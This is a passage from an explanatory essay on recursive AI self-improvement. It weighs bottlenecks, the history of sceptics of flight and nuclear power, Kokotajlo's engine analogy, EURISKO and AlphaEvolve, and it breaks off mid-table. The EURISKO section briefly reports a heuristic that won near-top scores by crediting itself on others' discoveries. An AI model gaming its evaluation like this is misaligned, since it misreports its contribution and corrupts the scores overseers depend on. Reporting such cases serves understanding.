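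Whether progress in chess and Go programs looks steady or exponential depends on the scale. Ord points out that the Elo ratings used in both games are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither scale measures how much a system has improved at AI research, which is what matters here.

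The growth models have a similar problem, because most of them count better AI as more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out an absurd consequence: enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. If quality matters more than numbers, a more capable AI might speed up research more than the models predict. But capability may also be harder to raise than efficiency, in which case the estimates of *r* would be too high.

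Thorstad says that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is therefore much weaker against a burst of progress that lasts a year or two and then fades. Such a burst would not meet his definition of a singularity, but it could still take AI far beyond human ability.

### How tight are the bottlenecks?

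Chollet and Thorstad expect bottlenecks to slow self-improvement, just as waiting for experiments limits what a faster mind can gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts". For example, if training an AI involves two computations that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers reduce one to almost nothing, the total roughly halves. Progress then stalls until they can improve the other.

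Time is a bottleneck too. In the faster column of the table, the ninth doubling takes two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could partly avoid this delay by improving a model they have already trained, or by finding quicker ways to train. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely. With rounds of fixed length, progress could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a large enough gain.

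Yudkowsky answers the general argument by saying that intelligent agents often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. This is a good reply to the claim that a bottleneck must stop growth permanently, but a weaker reply to the claim that bottlenecks delay growth, because people have often needed decades or centuries to get around them.

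How much a bottleneck slows progress depends on how well other inputs can replace the scarce one. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies a standard economic formula in which labour can only partly replace computing power. With one plausible setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. At that speed, a year of progress at the present pace would take about 12 days.

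## Why human flight was called impossible

People often answer the claim that machines will never do something by pointing out that experts once called human flight impossible. The usual example is a *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903, which put a working flying machine one million to ten million years away. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. This version leaves out the sceptics' reasons. Some were much better than the editorial's, and one was the same inference from "never yet" to "cannot" that Chollet makes about single brains.

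### The estimate of a million years

Two days before the editorial, Samuel Langley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had tested a full-sized aeroplane by catapulting it off a houseboat on the Potomac. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019) recounts that it went straight into the river with its pilot, Charles Manly, aboard. The anonymous editorial writer called the test a "ridiculous fiasco" and argued that its failure should have been expected.

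The full text, which AernaLingus transcribed on an online forum, contains an argument from evolution. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to become a good flyer, and a bird with no wings needed ten thousand. The writer thought that birds speed this up by wanting and trying to fly, whereas wood and canvas are passive. Mathematicians and mechanics might therefore need a thousand times as long to develop a flying machine, or one to ten million years. Even this estimate assumed that somebody would find materials with a better strength-to-weight ratio.

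The writer was partly joking, and made up both the starting figures and the factor of a thousand. The biology is also wrong, since birds did not evolve wings by trying to fly, and the change took millions of years. If it took ten million years, the same factor would put the aeroplane ten billion years away, more than twice the age of the Earth.

The main mistake was to assume that engineers must be slower than evolution. Natural selection can act only on variations that happen to arise, and every intermediate form has to survive and breed. An engineer can measure a wing, change one feature, copy a rival's best idea and use an engine from another industry. The Wrights went from their first glider to powered flight in a little over three years.

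The editorial also argued, more sensibly, that workshops never build exactly what the mathematician has calculated, and that a flying machine leaves little room for error. Such errors may explain the crash. Langley blamed the launching gear, but later historians have mostly blamed a frame too weak for its size. The argument was a good reason to expect early machines to fail, but not to expect flight to take a million years.

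Langley's second attempt failed on 8 December. Two days later, a week before the Wrights flew, the *Times* advised him to stop wasting his time and money. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) reproduces the passage.

### Newcomb's flyer that could carry an insect

The astronomer and mathematician Simon Newcomb was one of the most respected scientists in the United States. Many books quote him as saying that flight by heavier-than-air machines was "utterly impossible", but Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that none of them gives a source. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901, he declined to answer yes or no. He wrote that people might one day learn to control gravity, and then anything could happen. He wanted to know whether inventors could succeed without such a discovery.

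His main argument was about size. If a flying machine is doubled in every dimension, its weight grows with its volume, to 2³ = 8 times the original. Its wing area grows only 2² = 4 times, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the weight. The larger engine would deliver more than four times the power but less than eight. Thinner parts would save weight but be too weak.

Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would be the first to fly. A watchmaker would build it, and it would carry "nothing heavier than an insect". Animals seemed to confirm this, since most flyers are tiny insects, and the condor is said to have trouble taking off after a large meal. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper digest of an article he published in October 1903, gives another version, in which a tiny machine can carry one button. A machine twice the size might carry two or three, but never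 more than four.

The geometry is correct, but the argument leaves out speed. The lift on a wing is

lift = *k* × *S* × *v*²,

where *S* is the wing's area, *v* is its speed through the air, and *k* depends on its shape, its angle and the density of the air. Physicists had known since the seventeenth century that the force grows with the square of the speed, as *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter of a NASA history, explains. A machine flies level when its lift equals its weight. The doubled machine needs eight times the lift from four times the area, so *v*² has to double, and *v* has to rise by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. In general, a machine *n* times as long has to fly √*n* times as fast.

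Wilbur Wright used the same relationship in a talk to engineers the month Newcomb's article appeared. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), he remarked that a 30-mile-an-hour wind has more than twice the lifting power of a 21-mile-an-hour wind. The stronger wind is only 1.43 times as fast.

The required speed therefore grows slowly with weight. Suppose a one-gram flyer stays up at 4 miles an hour. A machine of the same shape weighing 750 pounds, roughly the weight of the Wrights' first aeroplane with its pilot, would be 340,000 times as heavy and about 70 times as long. It would need to fly 8.4 times as fast, at about 33 miles an hour. In his telegram home, Orville Wright reported an average speed through the air of 31 miles an hour.

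Among flying animals too, the heavier ones have less wing for each pound of weight. They need less because they generally fly faster. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* reported this pattern long before Newcomb wrote.

In the fuller text of his October article, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb wrote that a wing can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough. He calculated that a surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second. But in his scaling argument a few pages later, he did not allow for the larger machine flying faster.

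Part of the argument survives, because the larger machine also needs more power. Its drag grows eightfold along with its weight, and it must fly 1.4 times as fast, so it needs about 11 times the power from an engine that weighs eight times as much. The Wrights ran into this problem as boys. In their own accounts, collected in *The Early History of the Airplane*, they describe building larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and finding to their astonishment that the bigger ones flew worse. For any given type of engine, there is a size at which a machine can no longer fly, but that limit rises as engines improve.

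Alexander Graham Bell found another way around the argument. He pointed out that a designer can in effect combine many small models instead of enlarging one. Newcomb admitted this was true, but asked how anyone would join the forces of ten thousand watch-sized machines. The biplane is a modest version of Bell's idea, since a second wing adds lifting surface without lengthening the first.

Newcomb thought the underlying problem was materials. He wanted a sheet of metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh about 1.1 tons, but it would flop. The Wrights got the stiffness without needing a new metal, by stretching cloth over a light frame braced with wires. Their friend Octave Chanute, an engineer, had already built a glider this way, borrowing the design from truss bridges.

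### How would anyone land?

In an October 1903 article, quoted at length in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, Newcomb added an objection about landing. He imagined a man in an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet per second, held up only by its speed. If he slows down he begins to fall, and if he stops he falls "a dead mass". Newcomb didn't think even the most imaginative inventor had shown on paper how to reach the ground safely. He had already pointed out in 1901 that a steamship floats when its engine breaks down, whereas a flying machine would drop like a wounded bird.

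Glider flights had already answered this objection. A wing needs speed through the air, but not necessarily from an engine. A pilot who loses power can point the machine slightly downward, and gravity keeps it moving. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896. Wilbur Wright told the engineers in 1901 that he and Orville had landed at more than 20 miles an hour the year before without hurting themselves or damaging the machine.

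Newcomb also imagined speeds that were much too high. A machine with a hundred square feet of wing might have to land very fast, but the Wrights used about five times that area. On their first flight, the machine flew at about 45 feet per second through the air but only 10 feet per second over the ground because of a strong headwind. For later landings, they switched off the motor while still high up, coasted down and slid 50 to 100 feet along the ground.

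Newcomb thought the problem insurmountable partly because Hiram Maxim, an inventor whose huge steam-driven machine had briefly lifted itself off its rails, never followed up the experiment. This was weak evidence even in 1903. Maxim had spent $100,000 on the project, and he could have stopped because he ran out of money or patience, even if flight was physically possible.

### Why Joseph Le Conte withdrew the word "impossible"

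Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, made a similar argument in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1888. He wrote that no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds, so nature must have reached a limit there. He considered an animal's body a more effective machine than any people can build, and he estimated that a flying machine with its engine, fuel and engineer would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds. He concluded that a true flying machine was physically impossible.

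His first two premises were wrong. Palaeontologists have since found pterosaurs, extinct flying reptiles, that by most estimates weighed more than 400 pounds. Muscle also produces little power for its weight. A fit man can sustain perhaps a quarter of a horsepower, while the Wrights' motor, designed to weigh no more than 200 pounds, produced 12.

Le Conte withdrew the word "impossible" in 1894, after reading about Langley's experiments. Langley had moved flat plates through the air on a whirling arm and measured the forces on them. He found that a faster plate could fly at a flatter angle and, ignoring friction, needed less power to stay up. This weakened the assumption that no engine could be powerful enough for its weight.

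Langley's result holds only up to a certain speed, because drag eventually becomes too great. The Wrights later judged many of his conclusions about small angles "little better than guesswork". Even so, Le Conte was right to change his mind, because he had called flight impossible on the basis of a particular claim about power and weight, and the new measurements were directly relevant to that claim.

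Newcomb had probably seen the same results earlier. The opening pages of Langley's *Experiments in Aerodynamics*, first published in 1891, name Newcomb as one of three scientists on the commission that examined the work. According to Monash University, two of Langley's steam-driven models flew successfully in 1896. Each weighed about 25 pounds. Newcomb's prediction that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect was therefore doubtful in 1901, unless he meant to exclude machines without passengers.

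### What had changed by 1903

**Engines** had become much lighter. George Cayley, an English landowner, had worked out the basic form of the aeroplane by 1804, with a fixed wing, a body and a tail, and had calculated how much power it would need. But steam engines were far too heavy, and he turned to balloons for most of the next four decades. Introducing Wilbur Wright's talk in 1901, Chanute recalled that the lightest steam engine fifteen years earlier had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901 steam engines weighed 10 pounds per horsepower and petrol engines 12½ to 15.

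At 60 pounds per horsepower, the Wrights' 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, almost as much as their entire aeroplane with its pilot. But they didn't need an exceptional engine. They had asked manufacturers for a 200-pound engine that produced 8 horsepower, and when they couldn't get one, they built their own in six weeks with their mechanic, Charles Taylor.

**Wing data** had also improved. Lilienthal had found that curved wings gave three to seven times as much support as flat ones at small angles, according to *Chanute Experiments*. The Wrights shaped their 1901 glider to match his tables, but it lifted far less than they had calculated. One likely cause was a standard figure for air pressure that was too high, which made flight look easier than it was. The figure had gone unquestioned for almost 150 years, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Wilbur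 was so discouraged that he told Orville people would not fly for fifty years, as he admitted in 1908 (*5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, Business Jet Traveler).

The brothers then made their own measurements, testing nearly 50 model wings at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2½ degrees. Their 1902 glider confirmed the results. A propeller is a wing that travels in a spiral, so the measurements also helped them design propellers. Their first propellers turned 66 percent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's.

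Control was the hardest part of flight, and the sceptics barely mentioned it. Newcomb thought the whole problem was to move a wing through the air at the required speed. Wilbur Wright told engineers that men already knew, more or less, how to build wings that could lift an engine and a pilot, and engines that could drive them. He said they did not yet know how to balance and steer, and that once someone solved that, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

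Lilienthal had steered by shifting his body. This works badly on a large machine, because a gust pushes harder on a bigger wing while the pilot's weight stays the same. The Wrights twisted the wings instead, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and got more lift. The correcting force therefore grew with the size of the wing. Twisting the wings also tended to turn the machine the wrong way, which they eventually fixed with a movable rudder.

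The Wright brothers also practised far more than anyone before them. They estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, but they made nearly a thousand glides in September and October 1902. On 17 December 1903 their powered machine made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet.

### "Long sought and never found"

Le Conte and Newcomb mostly argued from physics. They named obstacles that other people could check, such as the weight of engines, the strength of metals and the danger of landing. But many sceptics had only past failures as evidence. In 1848 *Scientific American* called flying machines and perpetual motion "very old and unfortunate acquaintances", in an item that JF Ptak Science Books reprints. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had no faith in any flight except ballooning, and expected nothing from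 the trials he had heard of. Shortly before the Wrights succeeded, one of their neighbours joked that people would fly when they discovered perpetual motion.

Newcomb made the best case for this kind of pessimism. In 1901 he wrote that optimists were wrong to infer from the many wonders people had already seen that "a wonder long sought and never found" must also be possible. Someone in 1801 imagining the coming century would probably have predicted flying machines, but not railways, the telegraph or the telephone. In his view, inventors had succeeded mainly with things that hardly anyone had been looking for, and had still not achieved what people had long dreamed of.

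He suggested that engineers might one day have to give up on flight, as mathematicians had given up on squaring the circle. In the 1906 book he turned this into a rule that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover "some agency of which they have had no conception".

Newcomb was right that railways and telephones were poor evidence about flight. The better reference class was problems that many people had worked hard on without solving. His count is also fairer than Chollet's because it includes only real attempts.

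But Newcomb's list of long-sought wonders was biased, since a problem drops off it as soon as somebody solves it. Sailors had needed a way to find their longitude at sea for centuries, and governments had offered large prizes for one. John Harrison solved the problem in the eighteenth century with a very accurate clock, and by 1901 nobody counted longitude among the wonders long sought and never found. Harrison's solution also used springs and gears, so it fits Newcomb's rule poorly.

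The comparison with squaring the circle also fails because no known law forbade flight. By Newcomb's time, Ferdinand von Lindemann had completed the proof, in 1882, that the circle cannot be squared, and perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy. Around 1900 all three had much the same record of centuries of attempts without success, so nobody could have told from the record alone which one was about to be achieved.

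Newcomb's rule also has a broad exception for new agencies. If a light petrol engine counts as one, the condition for success had already been met, because manufacturers were selling such engines. Otherwise, flight is a counterexample to the rule.

The belief that flight was impossible lasted for some time after the first flights. In *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* (1955), the Wright brothers' biographer Fred Kelly describes how they flew over a cow pasture near Dayton, Ohio, in 1904 and 1905, beside a railway and a busy road. Passengers who had seen the flights came to a local newspaper to ask why it printed nothing about them. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor told Kelly. Kelly thought articles like Newcomb's had helped persuade editors that such reports must be false.

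In October 1903 Newcomb conceded that failure was not "a necessary conclusion from any past experience". Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in the autumn of 1905, but in the 1906 book Newcomb left out this qualification and called the case against long flights with known materials and forces about as complete as any physical demonstration could be.

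## What the comparison with flight shows

People who answer Chollet with the story of human flight rarely write the reasoning out. It runs roughly like this:

1. Before 1903 nobody had flown an aeroplane, and many able people concluded that nobody could.
2. The Wrights flew one, so those people were wrong.
3. Therefore people who think that an intelligence cannot design a greater one, because none ever has, are wrong as well.

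The first two lines refute the general rule that whatever people have long failed to do is impossible. One counterexample is enough to do that, and it undermines any argument that relies on the rule to get from "never yet" to "cannot." But line 3 doesn't follow. The number 9 is a counterexample to the rule that all odd numbers are prime, but we can't infer from it whether 11 or 15 is prime. Newcomb, though wrong about flight, was right to reject the optimists' slogan, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible."

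Flight also fits Chollet's claim less closely than it seems to. He denies that a single brain can design a greater intelligence on its own, but the Wrights were two people with a mechanic, and they built on Lilienthal's gliding, Chanute's trussed wings and decades of work on petrol engines. Chollet could credit their success to civilization, which he already expects to produce superhuman AI. So flight discredits a way of reasoning without being a counterexample to his claim.

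### Rutherford's moonshine

Nuclear energy is the other favourite example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London and, while crossing a street, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates Szilard's idea to 12 September 1933 and the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942.

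*Advent calendar #23* (Backreaction, 2011), a physics blog post, explains that Rutherford had a good reason for his remark. He was discussing an experiment in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had fired protons at lithium. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives the figures he used in a later lecture. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts, a unit of energy for particles, while a typical proton carried only one million. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. The machine therefore had to supply roughly six million times as much energy as it got back, and nobody has ever made that method produce more energy than it uses.

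It is less clear how broadly he meant the remark. Badash and colleagues quote a version that applies only to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has no such limit and calls hopes of atomic power "the merest moonshine". In another account, he doubted that people would ever control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

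Szilard's idea avoided the problem of aim. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element split on absorbing one neutron and gave off two, those two could split two more nuclei, and the number would double each round. After 80 rounds the total would be about 2⁸⁰, or 1.2 million billion billion, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Each round would supply the neutrons for the next, so the reaction wouldn't need an accelerator to keep it going.

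He didn't know of any such element. His first candidate, beryllium, was a mistake caused partly by an error in the published mass of helium. The right one, uranium, turned up in December 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that what they had taken for radium made from uranium was barium. This meant that uranium nuclei had split nearly in half. Badash and colleagues found hardly any sign that people had speculated about this in the previous forty years.

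Newcomb's rule is that people solve an old problem only with the help of some new agency. Nuclear energy fits this rule much better than flight does, though optimists tend to list the two together. The Wrights improved and combined things that engineers already had, while Szilard needed a phenomenon that nobody had yet discovered and was lucky that it existed.

Rutherford also once made almost the same argument as Chollet. He told a friend not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This was quite a good answer to the worry that an experiment might set off all the matter on Earth, since nature had been bombarding that matter with fast particles for billions of years. But it was a poor argument against a reactor, which somebody has to build from purified materials. Its premise was also false. In 1972 French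 scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained a natural chain reaction about two billion years ago.

In a paper that Backreaction describes, the historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible weapon. Badash and colleagues report some evidence that fits this. Around 1930 Rutherford told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he said publicly that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities. The evidence is thin, since the first remark may have been idle talk. But if Jenkin is right, Rutherford was hiding what he thought, so the episode is weak evidence about how well experts predict.

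Experts disagreed about atomic energy. Frederick Soddy, Francis Aston and Vladimir Vernadsky expected people to release it eventually. Robert Millikan and Albert Einstein were doubtful, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Someone telling the story today can therefore cite whichever experts support their point.

### Who chooses the examples?

*Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the same complaint about arguments from failed predictions in general. Both writers had used Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright to show that confident experts can be badly wrong. The reply agrees that they can, but argues that a few hand-picked cases don't show how often it happens.

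Famous failures are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that experts have made 1,000 confident claims of impossibility. If 99 percent were correct, about ten failed, and the chance of finding at least four failures to write about is 99 percent. If only 1 percent were correct, finding four is practically certain. Four famous failures therefore barely help us tell the two situations apart. Four claims drawn at random that all turned out wrong would be much stronger evidence, because with 99 percent accuracy this would happen about once in 100 million such draws.

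Some of the famous failed forecasts also look less wrong on inspection. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on If Anyone Builds It, a website warning about superhuman AI, recounts how Fermi dismissed the chain reaction with the word "Nuts!" Asked what he meant, he said it was a remote possibility, and asked again, he said 10 percent. One in ten events that a good forecaster gives a 10 percent chance should happen, so this isn't clearly a failed forecast. The exchange is still a good warning about vague language, and Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi was right that 10 percent was far too much to ignore.

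Examples that support the opposite conclusion are just as easy to list. People tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines and to square the circle with ruler and compass, and both are impossible. Ruler and compass can produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Squaring a circle of radius 1 requires a length of √π, and Lindemann's proof implies that √π can't be produced this way.

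Travel faster than light belongs on this list too. In Einstein's theory of relativity, the energy of a moving body of mass *m* is

*E* = *mc*² ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is its speed and *c* is the speed of light. At 99 percent of the speed of light this is about 7 times the energy of the same body at rest, and at 99.99 percent about 71 times. It grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*, so no finite amount of fuel is enough even to reach the speed of light.

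The flight story works equally well as propaganda for items on the second list. In the early eighteenth century Johann Bessler exhibited large wheels in Germany that he said would turn for ever. On a website devoted to them, an unnamed author retells the history of flight in a page called *Historical Perspective*: sensible people were sure it was impossible, Newcomb explained why, the *New York Times* told Langley to stop, and then the Wrights flew. The page never mentions the wheel, but a visitor to that site will know which other "impossible" machine to think of.

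If the story supports Bessler's wheel as well as it supports an AI that designs a greater AI, it doesn't help decide which of them is possible. The page also wrongly says that the Wrights used principles "completely unknown to Physics at the time", when they used known mechanics and better measurements. The mistake matters because the comparison works only if the aeroplane needed new physics, as a perpetual motion machine would.

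A count of how often expert claims of impossibility have failed would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published a systematic one. In a related exercise, the blogger Dan Luu scored old predictions by futurists listed on Wikipedia and found that all of them had poor records. This is a reason to distrust confident futurists, but it doesn't measure how often people are wrong when they say something can't be done.

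Such a count would be hard to make. Writers repeat the spectacular errors and forget the many people who correctly told an inventor that a gadget would never work. Also, a single success refutes a claim of impossibility, but only a proof or a law of nature can confirm one, so a large share of the claims would have to be counted as undecided.

### Birds, brains and laws of nature

Instead of counting successes, one can ask what distinguished the feats that people achieved from those they didn't.

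| Feat | Example in nature | Known law or proof against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered human flight | Birds | None | Achieved in 1903 |
| Large-scale release of nuclear energy | The Sun | None | Achieved by 1945 |
| Perpetual motion machine | None | Conservation of energy | Impossible |
| Squaring the circle | None | Lindemann's proof | Impossible |
| Travel faster than light | None | Relativity | Impossible, as far as anyone knows |
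| A mind that designs a greater mind alone | None | None | Unknown |

The last row matches neither group. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly. Brains show that intelligence is possible, and evolution shows that greater intelligence can come from lesser, but neither is an example of a mind *designing* a greater one. Arguing that brains prove this is possible, as birds did for flight, confuses the existence of intelligence with the design of a greater one.

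The missing example is not strong evidence of impossibility, though. Birds left a gap too, because no bird that can fly weighs as much as a person, and Newcomb's objection was about size. The telegraph had no model in nature. Engineers could manage the gap between bird and aeroplane because they had a formula for how much faster a larger machine had to fly. Nobody has a formula like that for how hard it is to design a mind, or for how the difficulty grows with the mind's ability.

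No known law rules out a greater designed mind, which is encouraging and separates this case from Bessler's wheel, but that doesn't show that one can be built. In 1901 no accepted law ruled out flight, and none ruled out travel faster than light either, because Newton's mechanics set no limit on speed. The Wrights flew in 1903, and in 1905 Einstein published the theory that put faster-than-light travel out of reach. A careful person in 1901 would have had little basis for guessing which feat people would achieve.

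### Faster aeroplanes, for a while

Even a perfect analogy with flight would support only a first success. It would not support an intelligence explosion, which requires each success to bring about the next, because aeroplanes do not design aeroplanes.

The Wrights' first aeroplane flew at about 31 miles an hour. According to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*, airliners roughly doubled their speed with the Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s, and the big propeller airliners built after the Second World War nearly doubled it again. The first jet airliner, the Comet, added almost 50 percent and passed 500 miles an hour. Speed had therefore doubled four times since the Wrights, in about half a century. Someone extending the curve in 1960 might have expected airliners to fly at well over 10,000 miles an hour by now.

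Airliners have slowed slightly since the 1960s. They now cruise at about 480 to 510 knots, compared with 525 knots for the Boeing 707, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* Mark Drela, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, says the main reason is fuel economy, since flying faster burns more fuel per passenger-mile. Concorde cruised at about 1,320 miles an hour, so faster airliners were physically possible, but airlines couldn't make such speeds profitable, and Concorde stopped flying in 2003. Meanwhile, fuel efficiency kept improving, according to AVweb.

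This looks much like the bottlenecks Chollet expects, where progress in one respect stalls while engineers work on another. The plateau shows that a dramatic first success need not lead to runaway growth. But it is poor evidence about a technology that can work on itself, as AI might, because aeroplanes, like computer chips, could not do the research that improved them.

### Kokotajlo's argument from engines

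The most careful use of the analogy is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. It makes a narrower claim, that one key input can matter more than understanding. Kokotajlo is responding to the argument that transformative AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood.

He imagines two people, Shorty and Longs, arguing in the late 1800s. Shorty says that once engines deliver more power for their weight than bird muscle does, somebody will build a flying machine within a few years. Longs objects that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or how they steer, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them. In the modern version, Shorty says the key inputs are the size of a neural network and the length of its training. He expects human-level AI fairly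 soon after developers can train a network as large as a human brain for the equivalent of a human lifetime.

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable for flight before he had data. He then had an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures for historical engines. The ratio rose over time, and flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

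His explanation is that evolution produces intricate designs whether or not simple ones would do. A brain ten times as large would need far more energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal, so natural selection favoured clever ways of saving energy and space. Engineers can often accept waste. Aeroplanes use much more energy than birds and can't land on a branch, but they work. If a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human-level AI, the brain would still look as complicated as it does. Its complexity is therefore almost no evidence that AI is hard to build.

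That seems right, so it's fair to ask the sceptic to name a property of the brain that AI really needs and that developers won't soon find. Kokotajlo sketches one such argument, that people need much less data than AI to learn something, though he doesn't endorse it. One reader later replied that EfficientZero, a game-playing program that learned from far less practice than its predecessors, had already undermined the claim that such progress would take decades.

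The historical half of the essay is weaker. The engine data are incomplete, and many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes those engines look worse than they were. Langley's aeroplane of 1903 is also hard to explain with a theory based on power. Its engine produced about 52 horsepower and weighed roughly 200 pounds, a power-to-weight ratio several times that of the Wrights' engine, but the aeroplane crashed into the river. Kokotajlo can answer that he was only predicting the decade in which powered flight would be achieved, not who would achieve it.

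He also argues that with engines a hundred times as powerful, people could have flown with very crude designs, and he suggests a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft, and Kokotajlo admitted the mistake. The error is small but revealing, because it concerns control, which Wilbur Wright had considered the unsolved part of the problem and which extra power does not obviously improve.

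Other readers questioned whether flight is typical. One proposed nuclear fusion as a counterexample. Fusion works in stars, and physicists have long known that they need high temperature and pressure and a way to control the hot gas, but by 2025 some seventy years of research had not produced a commercial power station. Another reader observed that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, which suggests that flight may be the easier of the two.

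Kokotajlo himself calls the precedent "weak evidence" and says he would like to see a study of other cases in which people tried to build something that nature had already produced. In a comment on *Failures in technology forecasting*, he argues against ignoring hand-picked examples altogether. If there have been only about 100 major inventions, he reasons, and two of them, aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2 percent of major inventions were surprises of this kind.

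His essay is about when people will build powerful AI and doesn't address whether an AI could design a greater one on its own. If he is right about key inputs, the answer may depend less on the AI's insight than on its access to computing power. A lone AI would then depend on chipmakers, much as the Wrights depended on an industry that had spent decades making engines lighter.

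## How far AI systems now improve AI systems

Failed human designers and early aeroplanes are only indirect evidence about what an AI can do. AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, which allows a more direct test. Step 4 of Chollet's argument would be clearly wrong if an AI designed a more capable successor with little human help, and the successor then did the same. The second round matters because the first AI might succeed by making easy improvements that its makers had overlooked, and progress might then stall.

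The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses "recursive self-improvement" strictly, to mean that AI improves itself without any human intervention. No company has reported this. Companies mostly measure how much faster they work with AI than without it, which doesn't show whether AI could make progress alone. Programmers would work far more slowly without compilers, the programs that turn their code into machine instructions, but a compiler can't design anything by itself. AI could likewise account for half of a company's progress and still make none without the company's staff.

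### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build a self-improving program more than forty years ago. His first attempt, AM, explored mathematics using a few hundred rules of thumb, or heuristics, he had written. It started from simple ideas about sets and rediscovered the counting numbers and the primes, but then found less and less of interest. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which suited sets better than numbers and which AM couldn't change. In his next program, EURISKO, heuristics could alter, combine and score other heuristics.

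EURISKO's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament of the war game *Traveller*, in which each player designed a space fleet on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. The program simulated battles between possible fleets and revised its designs, and the resulting fleet won. Its new fleet won in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. In his 1983 paper on EURISKO, Lenat took about 60 percent of the credit for the first win, because he had regularly sorted through the program's results and guided it.

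He also described a heuristic that quickly earned almost the highest possible score. He found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

EURISKO stalled too. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored each mathematical idea as a short program in the language Lisp, and a small change to such a program often produced another meaningful idea. For example, one program checked whether two lists were equal by comparing them item by item. Deleting the comparison of items left a program that checked only whether the lists were the same length, which leads to the idea of number. Heuristics were longer and more complicated, and small changes usually ruined them. Lenat concluded that such a program needed far more general knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a long project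 to write that knowledge down by hand.

EURISKO was an attempt at a program that improves its own methods, so its failure is much better evidence for Chollet's view than the life of someone who never tried. But Lenat identified a specific obstacle, and later developers found a way around it.

### AlphaEvolve

A language model trained on huge amounts of code can suggest changes that usually make sense. *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses this ability. A person supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models receive earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. The system runs and scores each edited version, then starts the next round from the best ones.

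Several of the programs it improved were part of the equipment for building AI:

| Task | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources |
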